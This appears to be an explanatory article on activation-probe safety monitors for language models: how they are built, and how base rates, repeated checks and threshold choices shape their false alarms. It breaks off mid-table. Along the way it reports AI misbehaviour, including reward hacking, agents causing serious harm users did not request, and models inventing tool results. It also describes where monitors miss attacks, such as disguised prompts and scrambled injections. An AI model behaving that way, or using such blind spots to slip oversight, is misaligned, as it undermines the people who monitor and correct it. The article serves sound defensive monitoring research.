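# Single-Number Alarms Built from AI Models' Internal States, and How They Fail

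## How does a model's internal activity become one number?

A language model takes in text and produces more, one small piece at a time, computing a huge quantity of intermediate numbers that its users never see. An activation monitor reduces these numbers to a single score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. It can be built to detect a request for help with a weapon, an attempted cyberattack, a lie, or a coding agent cheating on its task. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind activation monitors that Google DeepMind deployed in its Gemini models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic built for its Claude models.

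Such monitors are part of a wider effort to keep track of AI systems in use. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. Activations are one form of that other evidence.

### Tokens, layers and activations

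A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, 80 of them in Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B. At every layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. The model revises this list using information from earlier tokens and passes the result to the next layer. In Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, an activation has 5,376 numbers, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). A 200-token message therefore produces more than a million numbers at a single layer.

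Because each activation draws on earlier tokens, the same word gets different numbers in different contexts. "Kill" in a question about a frozen computer process and "kill" in a threat have similar activations in the model's early layers, but the activations diverge in later layers. Activations appeal to people building detectors because they contain the model's representation of the context, which a list of forbidden words lacks. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes activations as rich in information about a model's computations but, as raw numbers, opaque to human readers.

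Using a model's activations adds almost no computation, because the model has to compute them anyway to write its answer. A text monitor usually means running a second language model over the same words. Kramár and colleagues note that this could double the cost of running the system if the second model is about as capable as the first. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, put the extra cost at about 25% when the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku screens traffic for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For a simple detector on activations, the study used an illustrative figure of 0.1%, because the real one depends on confidential details of the model. A detector that uses every layer of a mid-sized model needs only some hundreds of thousands of operations per token, while even a small language model with four billion parameters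 needs about eight billion.

Only the party that runs the model can read its activations, because a customer who uses the model over the internet receives only text. The detector also has to run while the activations are still in memory, because storing them for later takes a lot of space. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* reports that one layer's activations for three billion tokens took up about 33 terabytes after compression. That is roughly 11 kilobytes per token, though a token is only a few letters long.

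### From activations to an alarm

The simplest detector is a linear probe, and building one starts with choosing a layer. Early layers mainly represent individual words and the last ones mainly help predict the next token, so developers often choose a layer in between. Kramár and colleagues used one from the middle of the model. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared layers on held-out data and chose layer 31 of Llama's 80. Anthropic's later probe uses all the layers, joining their activations into one long list.

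Next comes a list of weights, w, with one weight for each number in the activation. For token number t with activation xₜ, the probe computes

sₜ = w·xₜ + b

The dot stands for multiplying each number in the activation by its matching weight and adding up the products, and b is a constant that shifts the result up or down. Many probes then convert the result to a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which turns 0 into 0.5, 4 into 0.98 and −3 into 0.05. In a beginner's example from the *Tutorial* by Bau Lab, a university interpretability group, a probe takes the 768-number activation at layer 8 for the sentence "This movie was terrible" and returns "negative sentiment" with 98% confidence. The tutorial also warns that a successful probe shows that the information is present in the activation, but not that the model uses it, and this applies to every detector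 in this family.

To train the weights, the developer labels examples as harmful (1) or harmless (0) and runs them through the language model. An optimisation procedure then adjusts w and b, but not the language model itself, until the outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The usual penalty for an output p is −log p on a harmful example and −log(1 − p) on a harmless one. For a harmless example, the penalty is 4.6 for an output of 0.99 and 0.7 for an output of 0.5.

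The developer now has one score per token but wants one per exchange. Four ways of combining the scores recur in the literature. In the table, n is the number of tokens, S is the combined score, and exp(z) is e to the power z.

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Mean | S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n |
| Maximum | S = the largest of s₁, s₂, …, sₙ |
| Exponential moving average | eₜ = α·sₜ + (1 − α)·eₜ₋₁, starting from e₀ = 0; S = the largest of e₁, …, eₙ |
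| Attention weighting | aₜ = exp(q·xₜ) / [exp(q·x₁) + … + exp(q·xₙ)]; S = a₁(v·x₁) + … + aₙ(v·xₙ) |

The mean weights every token's score equally, while the maximum uses only the highest score. The exponential moving average lies between them. At each token, it gives the new score a weight of α and the previous average the remaining weight, so the effect of a single high score fades and a run of high scores builds up. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues set α at 0.5. Attention weighting uses learned shares instead of fixed ones. One trained list of weights, q, determines each token's share aₜ, and a second list, v, determines what the token contributes. The shares are always positive and add up to one. Kramár and colleagues run several such pairs in parallel and add the results. Other methods use only the last token's score, or average the scores over a short sliding window and keep the highest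 average.

Combining activations across tokens before scoring them, rather than after, can change the result. With a linear probe, averaging the token scores gives exactly the same answer as scoring the average activation, but taking the maximum before scoring generally gives a different answer from taking it after. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) takes the maximum over the activations before applying the weights, which is a different detector from one that takes the largest token score, though both are called "max". *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that scoring each token first also allows a heatmap of which words raised the score.

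Finally, the system compares S with a threshold τ and raises an alarm if S is higher. The operator decides whether an alarm stops the answer, sends the case to a detector that uses more compute, or refers it to a person. A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that nine in ten such exchanges are harmful, even though scores between 0 and 1 look like probabilities. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe was imperfectly calibrated in this sense, and they selected its most uncertain cases by taking those nearest the median score rather than those nearest 0.5.

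### A worked example

Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of thousands, and training had produced w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A four-token exchange, A, might then look like this.

| Token | Activation | Score 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 | Moving average (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | −2 | −1 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | (3, 1) | 4 | 1.5 |
| 4 | (0, 2) | −3 | −0.75 |

With the threshold at 0, the mean of −0.5 raises no alarm, but the maximum of 4 does, and so does the moving average, which peaks at 1.5. For attention weighting, suppose q is (1, 0), so that tokens with a large first number get most of the weight, and the contributions are the scores in the table. The third token then gets 81% of the weight, and the combined score is about 2.9, which also raises an alarm.

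The two rules can disagree even when each has its own threshold, as each does in practice. For example, if all four tokens in another exchange, B, have the activation (1, 0), each token scores 1, so B's mean and maximum are both 1. B then ranks above A by the mean but below A by the maximum. With a threshold of 0 for the mean and 2 for the maximum, the mean raises an alarm only on B and the maximum only on A.

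Whether the mean or the maximum works better depends on how harm appears in the traffic. The maximum is better at catching a single dangerous line inside an innocent document, while the mean is better suited to a conversation that is mildly suspicious throughout. The choice is harder for long inputs, because a short harmful passage raises the mean less and the maximum has more chances to spike by accident.

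### Three families of score

Trained probes need labelled harmful and harmless examples, and developers often have a language model write them. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o generate everyday and high-stakes messages, then discarded those whose rating was ambiguous and those that a simple word count could sort. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* reports that a handful of harmful examples can be enough. Training also has to account for labels that usually cover a whole exchange, so that even the innocent opening of a harmful conversation is labelled "harmful".

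A second way to obtain a score is to find a direction that stands for a concept and measure how far each activation extends along it. The standard recipe is the difference in means, which *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) writes as

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ is the average activation on texts that show the concept and μ⁻ the average on texts that do not. The score of an activation x is then x·v, often divided by the length of v. In the two-number world above, if harmful texts averaged (2, 0.5) and harmless ones (0, 1.5), the difference would be (2, −1). Those are the weights of the worked example, and b = −1 places zero halfway between the two averages. So a projection and a linear probe apply the same formula and differ in where the weights come from: subtraction in one case, a search for the fewest and mildest errors in the other.

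The method needs two contrasting sets of text, which do not have to be paired. Some developers write the texts specifically for this purpose. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) uses simple synthetic code examples to derive a direction for reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. *From Stories to Features* (2026) builds 1,036 directions from contrasting stories, with a thousand stories for each side of each concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses one short prompt per concept and subtracts the average activation over 100 unrelated common nouns. A direction can also provide the input to another classifier. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) projects the last token's activation onto a direction and trains a small linear model on the resulting number.

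A direction is less specific than its name suggests. In one of the models in *From Stories to Features*, the directions for warmth against coldness and for empathy against indifference have a cosine of 0.943, which is an angle of about 19 degrees. A cosine of 1 would mean the same direction, and 0 would mean no relation. Careful measurement can distinguish the two, but a text that scores high on one will tend to score high on the other, so an alarm named after either concept will pick up both.

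Anomaly scores need no examples of harm. The developer collects activations from traffic known to be acceptable and measures how far each new activation lies from them. This suits harms that nobody has foreseen or collected examples of. However, an unusual but innocent request can also score high, because the score measures unfamiliarity.

### What one number keeps and what it loses

All three are practical because a single number takes negligible computing and is ready as each token appears, so a system can stop an answer halfway through. An operator can plot the number on a dashboard, count how often it crosses a threshold, and write that threshold into a policy. Little else is feasible for a first look at current volumes. Goodfire cites an Anthropic investigation of security incidents that covered 481 million transcripts. But the number discards nearly all the information in the activations.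 In the worked example, the activations (1, 0), (2, 2) and (3, 4) all score exactly 1, however different the texts behind them. In Gemma 3 27B, which has 5,376 numbers per activation, an activation can move in 5,375 independent directions without changing a linear score. Combining tokens also hides where in the text the problem occurred, unless the operator keeps the token scores. To find out why a score is high, an analyst has to go back to the transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead translate activations into written descriptions, which a person can read and dispute, but producing them requires a language model.

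### Counting the errors

The alarm unit is the thing on which one alarm is counted, such as a token, a message, an action, an exchange or a whole task. The choice of unit changes error rates considerably. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues count an exchange as flagged if the score crosses the threshold at any point while the model is writing. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one harmless token in 10,000. If those errors were independent, it would flag about 9.5% of harmless 1,000-token answers. The true figure would be lower because errors tend to cluster in neighbouring tokens, but the rates per token and per answer would still be very different.

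A unit is harmful if it actually contains what the monitor is meant to catch, and harmless otherwise. Here are invented results for 1,100 exchanges.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless exchanges | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of harmful units that raise an alarm, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The other 20 are misses. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless units that raise an alarm, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Together the two rates make up the detector's operating point. Raising the threshold can lower both rates but never raises either, so a detection rate means very little without its false-positive rate.

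Researchers often compare detectors before setting a threshold, using AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic". The receiver operating characteristic is a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful unit scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose two harmful exchanges score 4 and 1, and three harmless ones score 2, −1 and −3. The harmful exchange scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

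AUROC averages over the whole curve, including parts where no operator would run the system because a third of harmless traffic would raise an alarm. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues considered the ordinary version unreliable for their purposes and used a variant restricted to false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. Neither version depends on how much of the traffic is harmful. The detection rate and the false-positive rate don't either, because each uses a single row of the table. The proportion of harmful exchanges, 100 in 1,100, was chosen arbitrarily and is far lower in real traffic.

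## How many of the alarms will be real?

In the invented results for 1,100 exchanges, 80 of the 130 alarms were real, so the detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are real, was about 62%. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all monitored traffic that is harmful. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful instead of one in 11, the same detector at the same threshold would have a precision of 0.16%, or about one real alarm in 630.

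### The arithmetic

Write π for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate. An alarm can come about in two ways. Either the exchange is harmful and the detector catches it, which happens in a share π × d of all traffic, or the exchange is harmless and the detector gets it wrong, which happens in a share (1 − π) × f. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

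precision = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

This is an application of Bayes' rule, which converts the chance of an alarm given harm into the chance of harm given an alarm.

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and its detector catches 95% of the harmful ones, raising 95 real alarms. A false-positive rate of 1% on the 999,900 harmless exchanges adds 9,999 false alarms, so only 0.94% of all alarms are real. At a rate of 0.05%, there are about 500 false alarms, and 16% of all alarms are real. For half to be real, there can be only 95 false alarms, which requires a false-positive rate of about 0.0095%, or less than one mistake in 10,000 harmless exchanges. The next table shows how these figures change when harm is ten times rarer or ten times more common.

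| Harmful exchanges per million | Precision at f = 1% | Precision at f = 0.05% | f at which half the alarms are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09% | 1.9% | 0.00095% |
| 100 | 0.94% | 16% | 0.0095% |
| 1,000 | 8.7% | 66% | 0.095% |

Catching more of the harmful exchanges would barely raise precision. At f = 1%, catching all 100 instead of 95 would raise it from 0.94% to 0.99%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 1.9%.

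*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests detectors for AI agents that an attacker has diverted from their task. One detector had a seemingly respectable AUROC of 0.879 and a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks. With attacks in 2% of runs, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. With attacks in 0.1% of runs, only 0.4% of its alerts would be real.

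Precision also depends on the kind of harmless traffic, because f is an average over all of it. At the same 2% attack rate, the detector's precision was 11.7% when the other runs were all ordinary and 3.9% when they were all "hard negatives", harmless cases that are easy to mistake for attacks. Precision on a test set is therefore a poor guide to precision in live use unless both the base rate and the harmless traffic match. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that benchmarks contain far more misuse than any real deployment, so neither their precision nor their F1 score, which combines precision with the detection rate, carries over.

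### An old problem in computer security

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied this argument to software that scans a computer network's logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is people's tendency to overlook how rare something is when they judge what a positive test means. Axelsson imagined a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting about ten records, so that about one record in 50,000 came from an intrusion. Even a detector that caught all of these records would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of them at the same false-positive rate, 58% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that such systems are limited by their ability to suppress false alarms, and found that several published detectors had false-positive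 rates ten to a thousand times too high.

With 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, precision is about 2%, and Axelsson expected the site's security officer to start ignoring them all. There were no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in places such as power stations and steel mills suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

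Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives more recent evidence from Claude Code, a coding agent that can ask its user to approve each command. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one request per session showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers were reviewing routine requests rather than alarms, and they had no code of their own at stake, but like people who review alarms, they were looking for a rare bad case among many harmless ones.

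Axelsson's formula applies unchanged to AI monitoring. So do the concern about inattentive reviewers and a prediction that the problem would get worse because faster computers would produce more logs without a matching rise in intrusions. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the security field still lacked a clear idea of how low the false-alarm rate has to be. But an AI company can estimate the base rate from its own traffic, while Axelsson had to assume one. A language model can also now examine the alarms first, instead of all of them going to one officer as they did at Axelsson's imagined site.

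### How rare is harm in real traffic?

OpenAI has published some of the most detailed figures on how often models misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) examined about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 from March 2026. Another model, GPT-5, graded the final answer in each for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It found that 15.9 of every 100,000 answers helped with violent wrongdoing, 4.6 contained extremist content, and 206.8 misstated or invented the results of tools such as web searches.

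Other studies estimate how common harms other than misuse are, which monitoring also targets. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% show signs of suicidal thoughts. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for the potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Anthropic estimates that severe cases occur in roughly one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject.

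*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can predict unethical actions, assumes a much higher rate: 8% of user queries are malicious, based on research from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues instead count what the model does in response to users, and *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges that its figure is only a stand-in for the rate of bad model behaviour. The last two columns below show the results of applying the detector from the worked example, which has a 95% detection rate, to each published rate.

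| What the study counted | Rate per 100,000 | Precision at f = 1% | Precision at f = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with extremist content | 4.6 | 0.4% | 8% |
| Messages with signs of psychosis or mania | about 10 | 0.9% | 16% |
| Answers that help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 1.5% | 23% |
| Messages with signs of suicidal thoughts | about 50 | 4.5% | 49% |
| Conversations with severe disempowerment potential | about 10 to 100 | 0.9% to 8.7% | 16% to 66% |
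| Answers that misstate or invent tool results | 206.8 | 16% | 80% |
| Malicious queries | about 8,000 | 89% | 99% |

At f = 1%, an operator who assumed a base rate of 8% would expect nine in ten alarms to be real. If the true base rate were that of violent wrongdoing, only about one in 67 would be real.

Comparable rates for misaligned actions by agents are harder to find. Anthropic re-graded Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 2.4% of those running in auto mode, where a classifier approves actions in place of the user. The share across all sessions, flagged or not, is unknown and presumably far lower.

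Nobody knows the true rates precisely, partly because the detectors used to count rare events make mistakes. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce a count of 10 cases per 100,000 even if there were none, more than double the published rate for extremism. Any real cases it missed would lower the count. People can read the flagged answers to remove false positives, but finding missed cases means reading huge numbers of unflagged answers. Williams and colleagues say their rates come from graders that they had validated but that may be imperfect.

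The rates also change. Extremist content went from 0.1 per 100,000 answers with GPT-5 to 2.0 with GPT-5.1, 0.8 with GPT-5.2 and 4.6 with GPT-5.4. For many categories, the rate varied more from week to week with the same model than between successive models. The sample also left out traffic from business customers, software developers and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, as well as temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Someone planning serious misuse might well prefer one of these unsampled channels.

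The base rate also depends on whether the monitor flags messages or users. OpenAI found signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages but 0.07% of weekly users, so the base rate is seven times as high for a monitor that flags users.

The worst harms may not appear in a sample. If a million randomly chosen conversations contain no cases, we can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about three in a million. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a sample of one million would probably miss. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) therefore recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates.

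### Repeated checks multiply false alarms

The worked example gave each exchange one chance to raise an alarm, but a monitor may check an agent at every step of a long task. Suppose a harmless task involves n checks, each with a false-positive rate of p, and the errors are independent. Each check stays silent with probability 1 − p and all of them do with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

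1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) calculates that when p is 5%, the result is 22.6% for five checks, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for twenty.

Real errors tend to cluster across steps, as they do across neighbouring tokens. Without assuming independence, Gao puts the chance of a false alarm on the task between p and np, capped at 1. It equals p if every harmless task that triggers one check triggers them all, and np if no harmless task triggers more than one. Ten checks at 5% could therefore produce false alarms on anything from 5% to 50% of harmless tasks, and the error rate per check is not enough to determine where in that range a system will fall.

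The upper bound is also useful for planning. If each task has 20 checks, a false-alarm rate of 0.25% per check keeps false alarms to at most 5% of tasks, however the errors are related. If the errors were independent, the rate could be 0.256%, which is barely higher.

If each of the million exchanges were instead a task with 20 independent checks, the false-alarm rate that made half the alarms real with one check, 0.0095% per check, would produce about 1,900 false alarms. Even if the extra checks caught all 100 harmful tasks, only 5% of the alarms would be real. False alarms multiply in the same way when an operator runs 20 detectors for 20 kinds of harm on every exchange.

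Claude Code's auto mode shows the effect in a working product, though its classifier reads text rather than activations. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own employees. If errors are independent, a session with 100 checked actions has a 33% chance of at least one wrongful block. Anthropic later reported that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a block, and called this evidence that the classifier was doing real work. But under the same assumptions, false alarms alone would produce a block in about 10% of sessions with 26 checked actions each, so the Gusto figure does not show how many of the blocks were correct.

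### When false alarms are affordable

Whether a precision of 1% is acceptable depends on what an alarm sets in motion. Let b be the harm that a response prevents when the alarm is real, and c its cost when the alarm is false. Responding pays off on average if

precision × b > (1 − precision) × c

or, equivalently, if b is larger than c multiplied by the number of false alarms per real one. In the worked example, that number is about 105 at a false-positive rate of 1% and about 5 at 0.05%.

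A cheap second check easily passes this test. If a language model could read each suspicious exchange for one cent, checking all 10,094 alarms would cost about $101, or just over a dollar per harmful exchange caught by the first detector. This is why companies build cascades, in which a cheap detector screens everything and sends suspicious cases to a costlier one. A person who spent five minutes on each alarm would need about 841 hours, or nearly nine hours per harmful exchange, and would probably be reading with little attention by the end.

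Review capacity often determines what share of alarms are real. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* cites a setup where people can examine only 2% of an agent's runs. In the worked example, 2% would be 20,000 exchanges. Only 100 exchanges are harmful, so if reviewers examined all 20,000, precision could not exceed 0.5%.

Low precision is much harder to accept when each alarm blocks a user. At a false-positive rate of 1%, someone who sends 100 harmless requests has a 63% chance of at least one refusal, again assuming independent errors. Auto mode limits the damage by telling the agent to look for a safer approach instead of ending the session. Anthropic says a false positive then leads to a single retry. Auto mode calls in a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. If errors were independent, three given actions in a row would all be wrongly blocked only about once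 in 16 million times, but an agent that retries something similar is likely to be wrongly blocked again.

OpenAI chose a more disruptive response for a model that works alone for hours or days. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. A user at their desk can do this quickly, but a false alarm in the evening could stop the work until morning. The company made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often.

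An operator can also raise the base rate by checking only traffic where harm is more common. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions, such as a transfer of money. If all 100 harmful exchanges fell within an easily identified tenth of the traffic, monitoring only that tenth would raise precision at a 1% false-positive rate from 0.94% to 8.7%. However, the alarm would miss any harm in the traffic it doesn't check.

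## How is the alarm threshold set, and does a good test score guarantee a good alarm?

Operators partly control the false-positive rate by choosing the threshold. Developers can fix the rate on harmless data, minimise a weighted sum of errors, or certify with a stated confidence that the rate stays below a limit. Each method needs a calibration set, which is data kept out of training and used to choose the threshold.

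### Fixing the false-positive rate

The simplest method is to score a large set of harmless conversations and put the threshold where only the desired share scores above it. For a rate of 0.1% on 10,000 conversations, the threshold is the score that ten of them exceed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic used WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and set their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of it.

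A threshold set to produce a given rate on one dataset can produce a different rate on another. On Anthropic's production traffic, two systems with this setting refused 0.073% and 0.038% of queries. Both rates were below the target, but one was almost twice the other. These figures include correct refusals, so the false-positive rates may have been lower.

Fixing the false-positive rate also determines the detection rate. The same team did the reverse for the first stage of a two-stage system. They chose a threshold that flagged the vast majority of known attacks from internal testing, which sent about 10% of all traffic to the second stage. This alarm rate was acceptable because a first-stage alarm only triggers another check.

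### Weighing the errors

At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues gave each kind of error a weight and chose the threshold with the lowest weighted average:

weighted error = (w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Each E is the error rate on one dataset. The weight w is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The team reasoned that attacks are very rare and that the detector should almost never flag an ordinary request, but could occasionally flag a security question. Only ordinary prompts and short attacks had validation data for choosing the threshold, so only the weights of 50 and 5 affected it. The weight of 2 affected the team's comparison of finished detectors.

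With these weights, one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic counts as much as ten points of misses. The weights apply to rates rather than numbers of cases, so how much a single miss counts depends on how common attacks are. If 100 exchanges in a million are attacks, one point of false alarms is about 10,000 exchanges and ten points of misses is ten attacks, so one missed attack counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms. If attacks were ten times rarer, it would count as much as about 10,000. An operator who copies the weights without checking the base rate may therefore be making a very different judgement about how bad a miss is.

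The results are sensitive to the weights. When the team first gave misses a weight of 1, the probe design they later selected wrongly flagged 0.21% of ordinary short prompts, but missed 17% of short attacks and 70% of attacks that Gemini had disguised as stories. Raising the weight to 5 increased false alarms to 0.7% and reduced the two miss rates to 9% and 42%. The weights also determined which of 100 training runs the team kept, so the threshold accounts for only part of this difference. The team also tried a strict cap on the false-positive rate, but the results changed in sudden jumps, which they found confusing.

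### Certifying a limit

Both methods rely on error rates in a sample, and the true rate may be higher. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 points each. For each dataset, they chose the lowest threshold that kept the false positive rate in the sample to 5%. The true rate was above 5% about half the time. Averaging the rate over five separate portions of the data did not help.

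The remedy is to set the threshold somewhat higher. Neyman–Pearson classification keeps one kind of error below a limit and minimizes the other. Tong and colleagues' method needs only the ranked scores of harmless examples, and it works for any distribution of those scores as long as the examples are independent.

Let α be the limit on the false-positive rate (in the first section, α was the weight in a moving average). Let δ be the acceptable chance of exceeding that limit, so that δ = 0.05 means 95% confidence. Suppose the developer has m harmless scores and uses the highest as the threshold, which is the most cautious choice the data allow. Let t be the score that a share α of all harmless units exceed. The true false-positive rate is above α only if the threshold is below t, and that happens only if all m scores are below t. Each one is below t with probability 1 − α, so all of them are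 with probability (1 − α)ᵐ. This must be no more than δ:

(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ, and therefore m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

The inequality changes direction because log(1 − α) is negative. At 95% confidence, the formula gives these minimum samples:

| Limit on the false-positive rate | Independent harmless units needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |

The minimum number of harmless exchanges needed to certify a false-positive limit is roughly three divided by that limit. In the earlier example with 100 harmful exchanges per million, half the alarms were real at a false-positive rate of 0.0095%. Certifying that rate as the limit would take about 31,500 harmless exchanges.

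With more harmless scores than the minimum, the developer can use a lower threshold and catch more harm. For a 5% limit and 100 harmless scores, the threshold can be the second-highest score. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) offers a weaker guarantee that allows a still lower threshold. It keeps the error rate within the limit on average over many possible calibration sets, but not necessarily for the developer's own set. Applied to false alarms, the rule picks the lowest threshold for which (k + 1)/(m + 1) ≤ α, where k is the number of calibration scores above the threshold. The table compares the rules for a 5% limit and 100 harmless scores, with chances calculated from the binomial distribution.

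| Rule | Threshold | Chance that the true rate is above 5% |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5% of the sample above the threshold | Sixth-highest score | 62% |
| Within the limit on average | Fifth-highest score | 44% |
| Within the limit with 95% confidence | Second-highest score | 4% |

The rule for averages also needs less data: at least 19 harmless examples for a 5% limit and 999 for a 0.1% limit. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes a certified threshold based on an inequality that bounds the sampling error at every score at once. At 95% confidence, that inequality requires far more harmless examples, at least 738 for a 5% limit and about 1.8 million for 0.1%.

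Limiting false alarms does not guarantee that the detector catches much. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested both rules on monitors that mostly used scores from a second model reading the text. They counted at most one alarm per output. Both rules kept false alarms within their guarantees, but detection depended heavily on the score. A classifier trained by one dataset's creators on part of that dataset caught nearly all the harmful outputs in the rest, while a general-purpose classifier caught less than 80% of those in another dataset. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, used the rule for averages to set a 10% limit on false alarms for a monitor that reads records of agents' actions. The monitor caught between 56% and 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark.

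The formula also fails if the examples are not independent. Ten runs of one task share the same instructions, documents and tools, so if one run scores low, the others probably do too. Suppose 60 calibration scores come from six tasks with ten runs each, and runs of the same task always score the same. The chance that all 60 are below t is then 0.95⁶, or 74%, instead of 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. The false-alarm rate would exceed the limit about three times in four, instead of less than once in 20. The developer should count tasks rather than runs. If a single alarm is enough to interrupt a task, the developer should use the highest score from each harmless task, which also accounts for false alarms building up over repeated checks.

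### Why a high AUROC can hide a useless alarm

AUROC summarizes performance across every threshold, but an operator uses only one, usually a very high one. The alarm's usefulness therefore depends on how many harmful units score above almost every harmless unit.

Suppose 6% of harmless units score above every harmful one and the other 94% score below them all. A random harmful unit then outranks a random harmless one 94% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.94. But to keep false positives to 5%, the operator has to set the threshold among the scores of the top 6% of harmless units. That threshold is above every harmful unit, so the detector catches none of them. With a stricter limit on false positives, the AUROC can be even higher while the detector still catches nothing. If 0.2% of harmless units score above all the harmful ones and the rest score below them, the AUROC is 0.998, but the detection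 rate at a false positive limit of 0.1% is zero.

For this reason, the LessWrong post *PSA* recommends that researchers report detection rates at false-positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. This requires a large test set, because 75 harmless cases are too few to distinguish a false-positive rate of 0.1% from one of 1%.

The AUROC also depends on which harmless examples the developer includes. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) examines a probe for detecting planted instructions in what a computer-using agent sees. The probe distinguished steps with planted instructions from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. When planted instructions were compared with scrambled ones instead, the AUROC was 0.489, slightly worse than guessing, and moving the threshold cannot fix that.

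### Four monitors with certified thresholds

Gao tested in four settings whether monitors with high AUROCs produce useful alarms once they have certified thresholds. Some of the events being predicted are harmless, such as a refusal, so a "false positive" here is an alarm without the event that the monitor is meant to predict.

| Setting | What the monitor predicts | Alarm unit | Calibration units without the event |
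|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether an input is high-stakes | One input | 69 |
| Refusal prediction | Whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request | One request | 372 |
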